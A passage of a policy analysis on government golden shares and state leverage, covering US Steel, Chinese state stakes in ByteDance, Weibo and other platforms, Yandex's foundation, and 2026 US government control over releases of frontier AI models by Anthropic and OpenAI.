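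He never had to choose publicly, because US Steel's workers stayed on the job under the old terms until after the election on 3 November. The union first reached a deal with Cleveland-Cliffs that raised base wages by more than 18%, protected health insurance premiums and committed the company to investing in its plants, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026). It reached a tentative agreement with US Steel within days. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reported on 19 November that the agreement covered more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites and included $4.5 billion of investment at plants where the union represents workers.

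The golden share probably made little difference to pay. US Steel had offered raises of about 18% in July, and Cleveland-Cliffs agreed to about the same without a golden share. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of talks affected each other. Susan Schurman of Rutgers University told Bloomberg Law that when one steelmaker settles, the other usually accepts similar terms to avoid facing a strike alone. Some of US Steel's promises to the government could therefore have influenced the terms at Cleveland-Cliffs.

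The union's agreement requires $4.5 billion of investment in union plants, whereas the $11 billion in the national security agreement can go to any US Steel plant. The two sums may overlap, so it is unclear how much of the $4.5 billion is new money. The union said its deal gave members more security than the national security agreement alone. A union can also enforce its own contract without waiting for a president to act. The union's agreement includes commitments to keep union plants operating, and if these cover Granite City, they may protect it after the veto expires at the end of 2027.

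The members still had to approve the deal, and the union had not set a date for the vote when it announced the terms. On 23 November, the World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026) urged members to turn the deal down as inadequate.

### The Harvard defence

The Harvard comment calls the golden share "a welcome new tool" for protecting the country's economy and security, arguing in part that the government can get such a share only if the company agrees. Nippon Steel did agree, and it had good lawyers and a year and a half to consider the deal. But it was bargaining with a government that had already blocked the purchase once, and PublicSource reports that the risk of a permanent block forced the company to improve its offer.

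Every condition on a regulatory approval involves some pressure of this kind, so pressure alone does not make the agreement unfair. Nippon Steel's consent is a better defense of the terms than of how officials apply them. The company accepted a veto over closures, but it did not agree to every refusal a president might make for the next ten years, and the affected workers and suppliers did not agree to the terms at all.

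The comment's argument about flexibility is stronger. Ordinary national security agreements tend to contain fixed rules. If US Steel had promised not to close Granite City before 2028, it would have had to keep the plant running even if nobody wanted its steel. With a golden share, the company can explain why circumstances have changed, and the government can approve the closure.

The government can also demand something in return for its consent. In the earlier example of a company that wanted to close a plant, the politician gained most by selling his consent. The flexibility that the comment praises makes such a sale possible. A fixed rule would have prevented it but might have kept a useless plant open. The government could keep most of the benefit of flexibility and reduce the risk by publishing each request for consent and the reasons for its answer.

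The comment also argues that many of the terms resemble those in earlier CFIUS agreements. That is fair for the contents, but the form is new, and the comment itself calls this the government's first golden share. David Plotinsky, the former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that it was "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews". An earlier agreement could have restricted the same decisions, but the comment gives no example of one that required a named president's consent.

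The comment's most ambitious argument compares the government to a principal and US Steel to its agent, which has to act loyally in the government's interest. It says that when the government uses its veto, it makes the company put the national interest before its own. This assumes whoever decides is pursuing the national interest, which is the point in dispute. If a president vetoes a closure to help his party, the company likewise has to put the party's interest before its own.

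The comment recommends golden shares only for foreign purchases that carry a moderate risk. It favors blocking the most dangerous purchases and warns that a golden share could deter harmless ones. It also suggests that Congress might add safeguards to the CFIUS process, but its support for this share does not depend on them.

### Secrecy and missing criteria

Critics object that the full agreement is secret. According to the comment, Section 721 imposes confidentiality, and Nippon Steel has disclosed the main provisions. Companies need to be able to give CFIUS sensitive information without it becoming public. But Nippon Steel's disclosures show that the law does not prevent the companies from publishing terms. They could release the definitions and exceptions for plant closures without revealing much about their technology or the military's needs. If they had, the workers at Granite City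 could have checked in September whether US Steel was allowed to stop their work.

The government has also published no criteria for giving or refusing consent. A defender could answer that nobody can predict which plants will matter in a future crisis, and that the charter limits the government to a list of subjects. The list does prevent some abuses, since Trump cannot use the share to veto a pay rise or choose US Steel's advertising agency. But it does not restrict his reasons for refusing a request on a listed subject, or stop him from making his consent depend on something unrelated. The New Republic's *Donald Trump Is Doing Socialism Now* raised the possibility that he would interfere in whom the company hires, or use the share for extortion. There is no public evidence that he has done either, though a demand made by telephone might leave none.

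The golden share could include criteria for using the veto even if crises are unpredictable. The Belgian energy minister could not predict gas shortages, but he still had to connect an objection to energy policy. A similar rule for US Steel might allow the government to block a closure only if the closure would reduce the country's capacity to make a type of steel needed for defence. Lutnick might have been able to meet that test at Granite City, but he would have had to specify which type of steel was at risk.

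The strongest argument for naming Trump in the charter is that voters who dislike a decision about US Steel know whom to blame, which is harder when a committee of agencies decides in secret. But the White House announced the first dispute, over the Granite City plant, only after the company had backed down, and described Lutnick as the messenger. Voters can hold Trump responsible, but they still cannot find out what he decided or when.

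## State shares and control of content in China and Russia

China's government holds small stakes in internet companies to influence what people in China read and watch, whereas the vetoes in US Steel's charter cover plants, investment and jobs. Officials call these stakes special management shares. Typically, a state-backed fund buys about 1% of the company that runs a platform inside China and gets a seat on its board, often with some say over content.

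Xi Jinping encouraged the use of golden shares in media companies in 2013, according to *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by Sayari, which sells corporate data. The shares would let a media company raise private money and grow without the state losing its influence. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a reprint from the Financial Times. In 2017 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), added the shares to its rules on online news. DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), says only that news services "meeting conditions" will come under the system, and that the CAC will work out the details separately.

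The buyer is usually a subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up in 2016. The CAC is also the regulator that licenses and punishes the platforms in which the fund's subsidiaries hold shares.

Abuse of such a share is hard to define. The 2017 rules require news services to keep to "the correct public opinion orientation", which in practice means the Communist Party's. An official who uses a share to suppress criticism of the party is therefore using it as intended. If he used it to hide a story about his brother's business, that would be abuse even by the party's standards, but outsiders would probably never hear of it.

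### ByteDance's Beijing unit

ByteDance, which created TikTok, is a Cayman Islands company. Its main Chinese unit, then called Beijing ByteDance Technology, held licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. On 30 April 2021, WangTouZhongWen registered a 1% stake in this unit. BNN Bloomberg (2021) listed WangTouZhongWen's three state owners as the China Internet Investment Fund, the national broadcaster China Media Group and the Beijing city government's investment arm.

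They paid a token 2 million yuan, which values the whole unit at 200 million yuan, or about $31 million. Douyin brings in most of ByteDance's revenue in China, and China accounts for about 80% of the group's total, according to *TikTok’s Identity Crisis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

WangTouZhongWen could name one of the unit's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Years earlier, he had written on Weibo that Chinese "traitors" who preached human rights and freedom should go to hell. The company documents that the Financial Times saw gave him several powers:

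- He votes on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives.
- The unit needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in charge of censorship.
- He chairs a "content safety committee" or picks its chair.
- He can call a board meeting whenever he wants, and the board has to meet at least once a quarter.

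The other two directors can outvote Wu on some business questions, but they cannot replace the editor-in-chief without him. WangTouZhongWen holds the share, and Wu formally makes the decisions, though he presumably follows instructions from the CAC. The reported terms do not require him to give reasons or answer within a fixed time.

ByteDance said the unit had no ownership of its global operations and no "visibility or input" into them. In 2022 it dropped "ByteDance" from the unit's name, renaming it Beijing Douyin Information Service. Two people briefed on the change told the Financial Times that executives wanted to distance the company's products abroad from Wu.

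Trump's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's US business is unlikely to have been China's original reason for taking the stake, although Sayari cites press reports that China was responding to it. Ye, a Reuters journalist, reported that ByteDance had agreed to the golden share in late 2019, well before Trump's order of August 2020 and a year and a half before the share appeared in the company register. The American dispute may still have affected the final terms.

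### Weibo, Alibaba and Tencent

Weibo, a social network similar to X, is the best documented of the other cases because its parent is listed in New York and Hong Kong and must tell investors about the state's rights. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, so a Chinese company called Weimeng holds the licences and domain names. The parent controls Weimeng through contracts. Four employees own 99% of Weimeng, and a state fund owns the other 1%.

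According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the fund can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and has "veto rights over certain matters related to content decision" and over some future fundraising. The report does not specify the content matters. The four employees have promised to transfer their shares to Weibo's subsidiary on request, but the state fund has not signed such a contract, so Weibo cannot buy it out.

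The state also has little money at stake. Weimeng and a sister company paid Weibo's own subsidiary $651.6 million in service fees in 2025, under contracts that move almost all of the economic benefits out of the two companies. If a content decision reduces Weibo's advertising revenue, the fund loses almost nothing, much like a government with a £1 golden share.

| Company | Stake dated | State holder of the 1% | Price | Known rights |
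|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | April 2020 | China Internet Investment Fund | 10.7 million yuan | One of three directors; some vetoes over content and fundraising |
| ByteDance | April 2021 | The same fund, with two other state bodies | 2 million yuan | One of three directors; veto over the editor-in-chief |
| Kuaishou | October 2022 | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Not reported | A director |
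| Alibaba | January 2023 | China Internet Investment Fund | Not reported | A director |
| Tencent | October 2023 | China Internet Investment Fund | 600,000 yuan | Not public |

The Alibaba stake is in a subsidiary called Guangzhou Lujiao. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service Youku and its browser UCWeb. The subsidiary's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. The state had acquired special rights in a second Alibaba unit a few months earlier, according to Inquirer Business' *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* (2023).

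Outsiders often have to rely on matching names like this. Sayari points out that Chinese company records do not label golden shares, so researchers look for a stake of about 1%, a state body further up the chain of owners, and a new director with no previous link to the company. These clues can show that the state has bought a stake, but not what rights it has.

Kuaishou, a video app, shows how large that gap can be. A Beijing broadcaster took 1% of Kuaishou's main Chinese unit, and a former executive of one of the broadcaster's subsidiaries joined the unit's board. Yang and Goh report in *China's Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business* that Kuaishou later denied "online rumours" that the broadcaster could veto its business decisions, but said the unit was cooperating with the broadcaster on content. Both statements could be true if the broadcaster's rights covered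 only content.

Companies seem to care which state body becomes their shareholder. In January 2023 Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, was pushing for a state shareholder from its home city of Shenzhen, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. Both may have expected a local government to be easier to deal with, since it would want them to keep paying taxes and hiring people. In October a subsidiary of the CAC's fund bought the Tencent stake instead.

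### What officials could already do

The Chinese state could control these platforms long before it owned any part of them. Under the 2017 rules, an online news service needs a three-year licence. It must delete prohibited content, may republish news only from approved outlets, and must submit new features with "social mobilization capability" for a security assessment. The fines are small, at most 30,000 yuan, but officials can stop a service from updating its news or refuse to renew its licence.

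| | Powers under the 2017 rules | What the share adds at ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| **Editor-in-chief** | The company must register the appointment and any change with the regulator | A state director must approve the appointment or dismissal |
| **Prohibited posts** | The company must delete and report them | The state director chairs the content committee or picks its chair |
| **Information** | Inspections and reports from the company | A seat at every board meeting |
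| **Mergers, profits and executive pay** | Little, apart from registering changes of ownership | One vote out of three |

The Communist Party also has committees inside companies. By 2022, about 37% of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen had written a role for these committees into their charters, up from 6% in 2018, according to research by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt summarised in Stanford Law School's *China’s new way to control its biggest companies*. ByteDance is not listed there, but it also has a party committee. Sayari identifies the committee's secretary, Zhang Fuping, as ByteDance's editor-in-chief. If Zhang already had both jobs when Wu arrived, the veto over the editor-in-chief let one party official protect another's position.

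### How much the share adds

Jamestown Foundation (2024), an American research institute, takes the strongest view of the share's importance, arguing that the board seat allows "direct influence" over ByteDance's operations, including how it manages TikTok's algorithm. But the reported articles of association give Wu power only over the editor-in-chief and content in China, and the state has no stake in the parent company. Like any senior party official, he could still influence TikTok informally, for example by pressing colleagues in Beijing who work on both TikTok and its Chinese version.

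The Harvard forum's essay makes the narrower claim that the share gives the CAC's representative editorial influence over Douyin. The documents support this claim much better.

Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang and Goh (2021) that he expected the stakes to turn technology companies into something like lightweight state enterprises. That seems too strong, since Wu has only one vote in three as a director, but Wu's say over mergers and profits goes well beyond anything censorship law required.

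Oster and Osawa, reporting on the ByteDance stake for The Information, a technology news site, described it as part of a long effort to extend the oversight of newspapers and television to online media. Mueller and Farhat, in *TikTok and US national security*, criticise the case against TikTok for not explaining how control of a single app could endanger a whole country. Similarly, anyone who says that the 1% stake changed Douyin's content should be able to name something the state director achieved that an order from the CAC could not have.

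Zhang (2022), a legal scholar, suggests timing as one possible answer. In 2021 the CAC advised the ride-hailing company Didi to complete a security review before selling shares in New York. Didi ignored the advice and raised $4.4 billion. The CAC announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually had to leave the New York exchange. According to *China's golden tech grab*, the version of the article in the Oman Observer, a golden share might have let the two sides settle the disagreement inside the company before the sale, sparing investors an unpleasant surprise. Zhang nevertheless judged golden shares "not much better" than the unpredictable crackdown they seemed likely to replace.

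Early intervention probably matters for content too. When a censor orders a platform to remove a video, some people have already seen it, and someone can leak the order. A director who persuades the content committee not to promote such videos leaves much less evidence. The main effect of the share may therefore be to make state control less visible, rather than to make it possible.

### Chinese AI developers

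State money is common in Chinese AI. By 2021, the CAC's fund had invested in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk. The government also appears in the financing histories of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading developers of language models, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). State-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed to the private-equity funds that one Chinese data company tracked in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

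However, an ordinary investment differs from a special management share. None of these reports establishes that the state has a board seat or a veto over content at DeepSeek, Zhipu, SenseTime or CloudWalk.

The clearest overlap between state shares and AI development is at ByteDance and Alibaba, which were both preparing new flagship AI models in January 2026, according to The Information. But the documented shares are in units that run video, news and browser services. Whether Wu has any say over ByteDance's chatbots depends on which unit operates them and how its articles of association define a media platform. The state hardly needs that power, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

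### Yandex and its foundation

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, also had a state-linked veto share, but it covered ownership, not content. In 2009 the company's Dutch parent sold a "priority share" to the state-owned bank Sberbank for €1. Its only right was to veto the sale of more than 25% of Yandex, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank acquires priority share in Yandex*. Yandex had invited several state companies to compete for the share and chose Sberbank partly because the bank had no direct interest in the internet or media, which was a sensible precaution against capture by a rival.

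Ten years later the government wanted more. A bill in parliament would have limited foreign ownership of Yandex to 20%, which sponsors later softened to 49%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*. Most of Yandex's shares traded in New York, so even the threat was expensive for its investors. After long talks with the Kremlin, which Stanovaya (2019) describes, Yandex proposed a new Public Interest Foundation in November 2019. Sberbank gave up its share for €1, and the foundation received one with wider powers. It could:

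- stop any person or group from building up more than 10% of the votes
- veto the sale of important intellectual property
- veto transfers of Russian users' personal data to foreign companies
- temporarily replace Yandex's management, as Hult notes.

The bill's sponsor then withdrew it. The government had obtained a stronger veto by threatening a law, and Yandex had avoided a forced change of owners. In the announcement reproduced by GuruFocus, Yandex's chairman, John Boynton, said the plan balanced "the concerns of public authorities" with the interests of shareholders, employees and users.

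Control of the foundation was deliberately divided among several groups. Its board had 11 members, all Russian citizens, according to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*. Five represented universities, three came from other institutions, including the main lobby group for big business, and three were Yandex managers. No ministry had a seat. But leading Russian universities depend on the state for money and for the appointment of their rectors, so the government could expect the board to consider its views on any issue it cared about.

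None of the foundation's listed powers covered news. Yandex News chose the headlines on one of Russia's most visited home pages, and the state influenced those headlines by other means. A law in force since 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false reports unless the reports were copied from registered media outlets. Yandex responded by dropping unregistered sources. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a former head of the service, Lev Gershenzon, accused the company of hiding the war from its users and urged its staff to resign. The European Union sanctioned Yandex's deputy chief executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan, that March, partly over the same complaint.

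Yandex then left the news business. In September 2022 it handed Yandex News and the blogging platform Zen to VK, a state-linked internet company, in exchange for a food delivery service. VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, is the son of one of Putin's most senior aides.

The rest of the company broke up in 2024, when the Dutch parent sold the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, to a group that included Yandex managers and a fund belonging to the oil company Lukoil. Russian rules capped the price at half the market value. The parent kept a few businesses abroad, renamed itself Nebius and now builds data centres for AI. The foundation was to keep a golden share in the new Russian company, while a managers' fund received a second share with its own vetoes, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*.

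The official worry in 2019 was that foreigners might take control. The sale dealt with that worry, but the golden share remained. The foundation may still help prevent any one Russian owner from becoming too powerful, including one the Kremlin has not approved.

### Separating the share from the state

Yandex News shows that a state can change what a platform publishes without a veto share over content. Such a share may still add to the state's control in China, where the state director is much more closely involved in daily decisions.

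To find out, researchers could save political posts as they appear and check later which ones are gone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Weibo deleted 10% of such posts in the year before the state bought its stake in April 2020 and 16% in the year after. Over the same period, Douyin's rate rose from 8% to 13%, though it had no registered state shareholder yet. Weibo's rate rose by six percentage points and Douyin's by five, so at most one point of Weibo's increase would look like an effect of the stake.

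Even that point would be doubtful. The pandemic began just before April 2020, and censors may have cared more about Weibo, where people argued about it in public. ByteDance had already agreed to a state share in late 2019 and might have tightened its controls early, which would make Douyin a poor comparison. By the end of 2023 almost every large platform had a state shareholder, which left few to compare with. The CAC also presumably bought into the platforms that worried it most, and it would have watched those more closely even without a share.

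Internal records would be more convincing. The minutes of ByteDance's content safety committee might show Wu blocking an editor whom the other directors wanted, or removing material that no law or CAC order covered. A former employee could describe a decision that changed after Wu objected.

There is almost no public evidence of state shareholders influencing specific content. The articles and Weibo's filings show what some state directors are allowed to do, and unnamed insiders have described what the CAC hoped to achieve at Alibaba. Kuaishou's remark about cooperating with its new shareholder comes closest, but it does not identify any post.

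## US government leverage over AI developers in 2026

By early December 2026, no American frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) had publicly issued a golden share to the US government. Even so, officials had decided when some of these companies could release their products. In June, they made Anthropic, which develops Claude, withdraw its two most powerful models. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

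AI developers don't even have a public list of the decisions that need government consent, as US Steel does in its charter. The government has relied on procurement law, export controls, requests and voluntary commitments, so the rules have differed each time.

| 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | Published criteria | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February:** Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Defense secretary | Two procurement laws | A definition in the law | Yes; Anthropic sued |
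| **2 June:** order on early access to models | President; a spy chief chooses which models count | No statute named | None; the benchmark is classified | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| **12 June:** export controls on two Claude models | Commerce secretary | Export control law | None specific to AI models | Narrow; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling |
| **26 June:** limited release of GPT-5.6 | Not disclosed | None cited | None | No order to challenge |
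| **29 September:** White House accord | White House and the companies | Voluntary commitments | Standards due in January 2027 | No order to challenge |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps its models out of Pentagon contracts. OpenAI signed a contract for classified Pentagon systems the next day, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

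Any customer may stop buying from a supplier it disagrees with, but the label also affected what other Pentagon contractors could buy. Congress wrote the laws behind the label to deal with adversaries who might sabotage a system. Officials argued that a supplier that reserved the right to refuse some uses might disable or alter its technology during an operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under the second law. The administration was still trying to keep the label in August.

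This is the only one of the five episodes in which a judge has examined the government's motive. Judge Lin did not need internal papers like those in the Westminster case, because she could compare the Pentagon's explanation with a legal definition, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company openly.

### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order:

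1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

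Each step is voluntary for the developer. The order also says that its section on model releases must not be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST, a standards agency, access to major new models before and after release.

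The 30 days limit how long the government can have a model to itself, but they are not a deadline for a decision. The Belgian decrees treated silence as consent after 21 days, and the order has no such rule. A developer cannot sue under the order if officials treat it unfairly, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Observers disagreed about what the order would do in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued at the signing that the order was really setting up mandatory approval. An essay on Just Security, a legal website, argued that the administration could not impose licensing without a statute and that courts would immediately block any attempt. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department found a statute to use for licensing.

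### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On 12 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

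Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China, but never one this broad. The public first learned of the order from Anthropic, and could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

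News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. The Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times says he did not explain why they were necessary. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he cited the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation covers but did not describe the evidence or connect that risk to a ban on a user in, say, Canada.

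The evidence seems to have come from another company. Citing public reports, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This could have let users direct the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. If the company that complained competes with Anthropic, it had a commercial motive, though its warning could still have been accurate.

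#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Both depend on something being exported. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users type questions and receive answers. They never see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote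 use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked them.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with great effort, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export.

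No judge ruled on whether Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that he had. It dropped the case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case would have been hard to win anyway, because the 2018 act exempts the department from the ordinary statute on court review of agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that officials violated the constitution or acted entirely outside the law.

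#### How the models came back

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked what the factual basis for the decision was, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, what criteria Anthropic had to meet, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored". It requested answers by 26 June.

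That day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

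The department used its power of refusal to obtain promises. These concerned security, so they fit the stated purpose much better than an investment in a marginal district would. But outsiders do not know everything Anthropic agreed to, and Lutnick's phrase about "releases" could cover models it had not yet built. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

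#### Security or retaliation

Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic again. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes a comment that officials were probably not "that seriously spooked by the model" and were continuing the feud over military use. The most helpful evidence would be about rival models, which House members asked about. If those models had the same weakness and stayed online, a security motive alone would not explain why Lutnick chose Anthropic.

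Other evidence suggests the security concern was real. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, also faced limits on a new model within two weeks.

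However, the government treated the two companies unequally. It sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic a legal order, with penalties, after customers had started to rely on its product. The timing of the warning may explain part of that difference. As with the plant that makes submarine steel, a good security argument would make any second motive hard to detect.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

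OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become the permanent norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

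The government cited no law, published no reasons and did not name the official who made the request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Altman then said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The changes could have been better safeguards against hacking or something unrelated to security.

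OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best products overnight. A company in that position may comply because it shares the government's concern, fears an order, or wants help with something else later. The government gets the same result in each case, and without an order the company has nothing to challenge in court. The same was true of Lutnick's phone call about Granite City.

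### A licensing system without published rules

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Officials described it to some companies at the White House on 4 August, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports its contents based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is responsible.

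The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap if the purpose is to prevent irreversible harm, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. The administration may have judged that open models were not yet dangerous enough to need review, or it may not have wanted to slow them down.

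Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, used freedom of information law to request the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies. It sued four government bodies on 1 September to get them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information.

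Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. In the centre's article, he argues that no single step created it and that the export controls gave force to a programme that was voluntary only in name. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare in October, lists what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

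The label fits Anthropic's case almost literally, since Lutnick required a licence. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI neither asked for a permit nor received a refusal. Two releases in one month are also little evidence of a permanent system. But the label makes the process sound fairer than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence usually has published criteria, a deadline and some form of appeal, while AI developers have faced the delay of licensing without these protections.

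Choosing the trusted partners also lets officials hand out a valuable benefit. Early access to a model that finds software flaws could help a bank or a utility protect itself months before its competitors. Conner raises the possibility that one party's national committee, but not the other's, could get early access before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the framework has no public rule against it.

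### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord also covers existing systems. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

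The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. This may only be awkward scheduling, since an audit takes longer than a month. If the administration publishes the standards, they could be the first published criteria in any of these dealings.

The accord does not give the government a veto over a model, but a bad audit could give officials a reason to use export controls or to ask a company to wait. A company that thinks an auditor has treated it unfairly would have no obvious body to appeal to, because it would have received no formal order.

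### Proposals for the government to own shares

While officials were restricting releases, politicians and companies were discussing public ownership. Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The federal government had already taken stakes in about 40 companies, including Intel and the rare earths miner MP Materials.

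Most of these stakes are investments without veto power. Intel's August 2025 announcement described the government's 9.9% stake as passive, with no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government can still influence whether Intel sells its factories. If Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. If the market price is well above $20, that purchase would cost the other shareholders money, which discourages a sale but doesn't forbid it.

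| | Government's stake | Votes or veto |
|---|---|---|
| **US Steel** | One share with no claim on profits | Veto over listed decisions, and one director |
| **Intel** | 9.9% | Votes, mostly committed to the board's side |
| **OpenAI's proposal** | 5% of each leading AI developer | Not settled; the aim is to share profits |
| **Sanders's bill** | 50% of the largest AI companies | Votes and half of each board |

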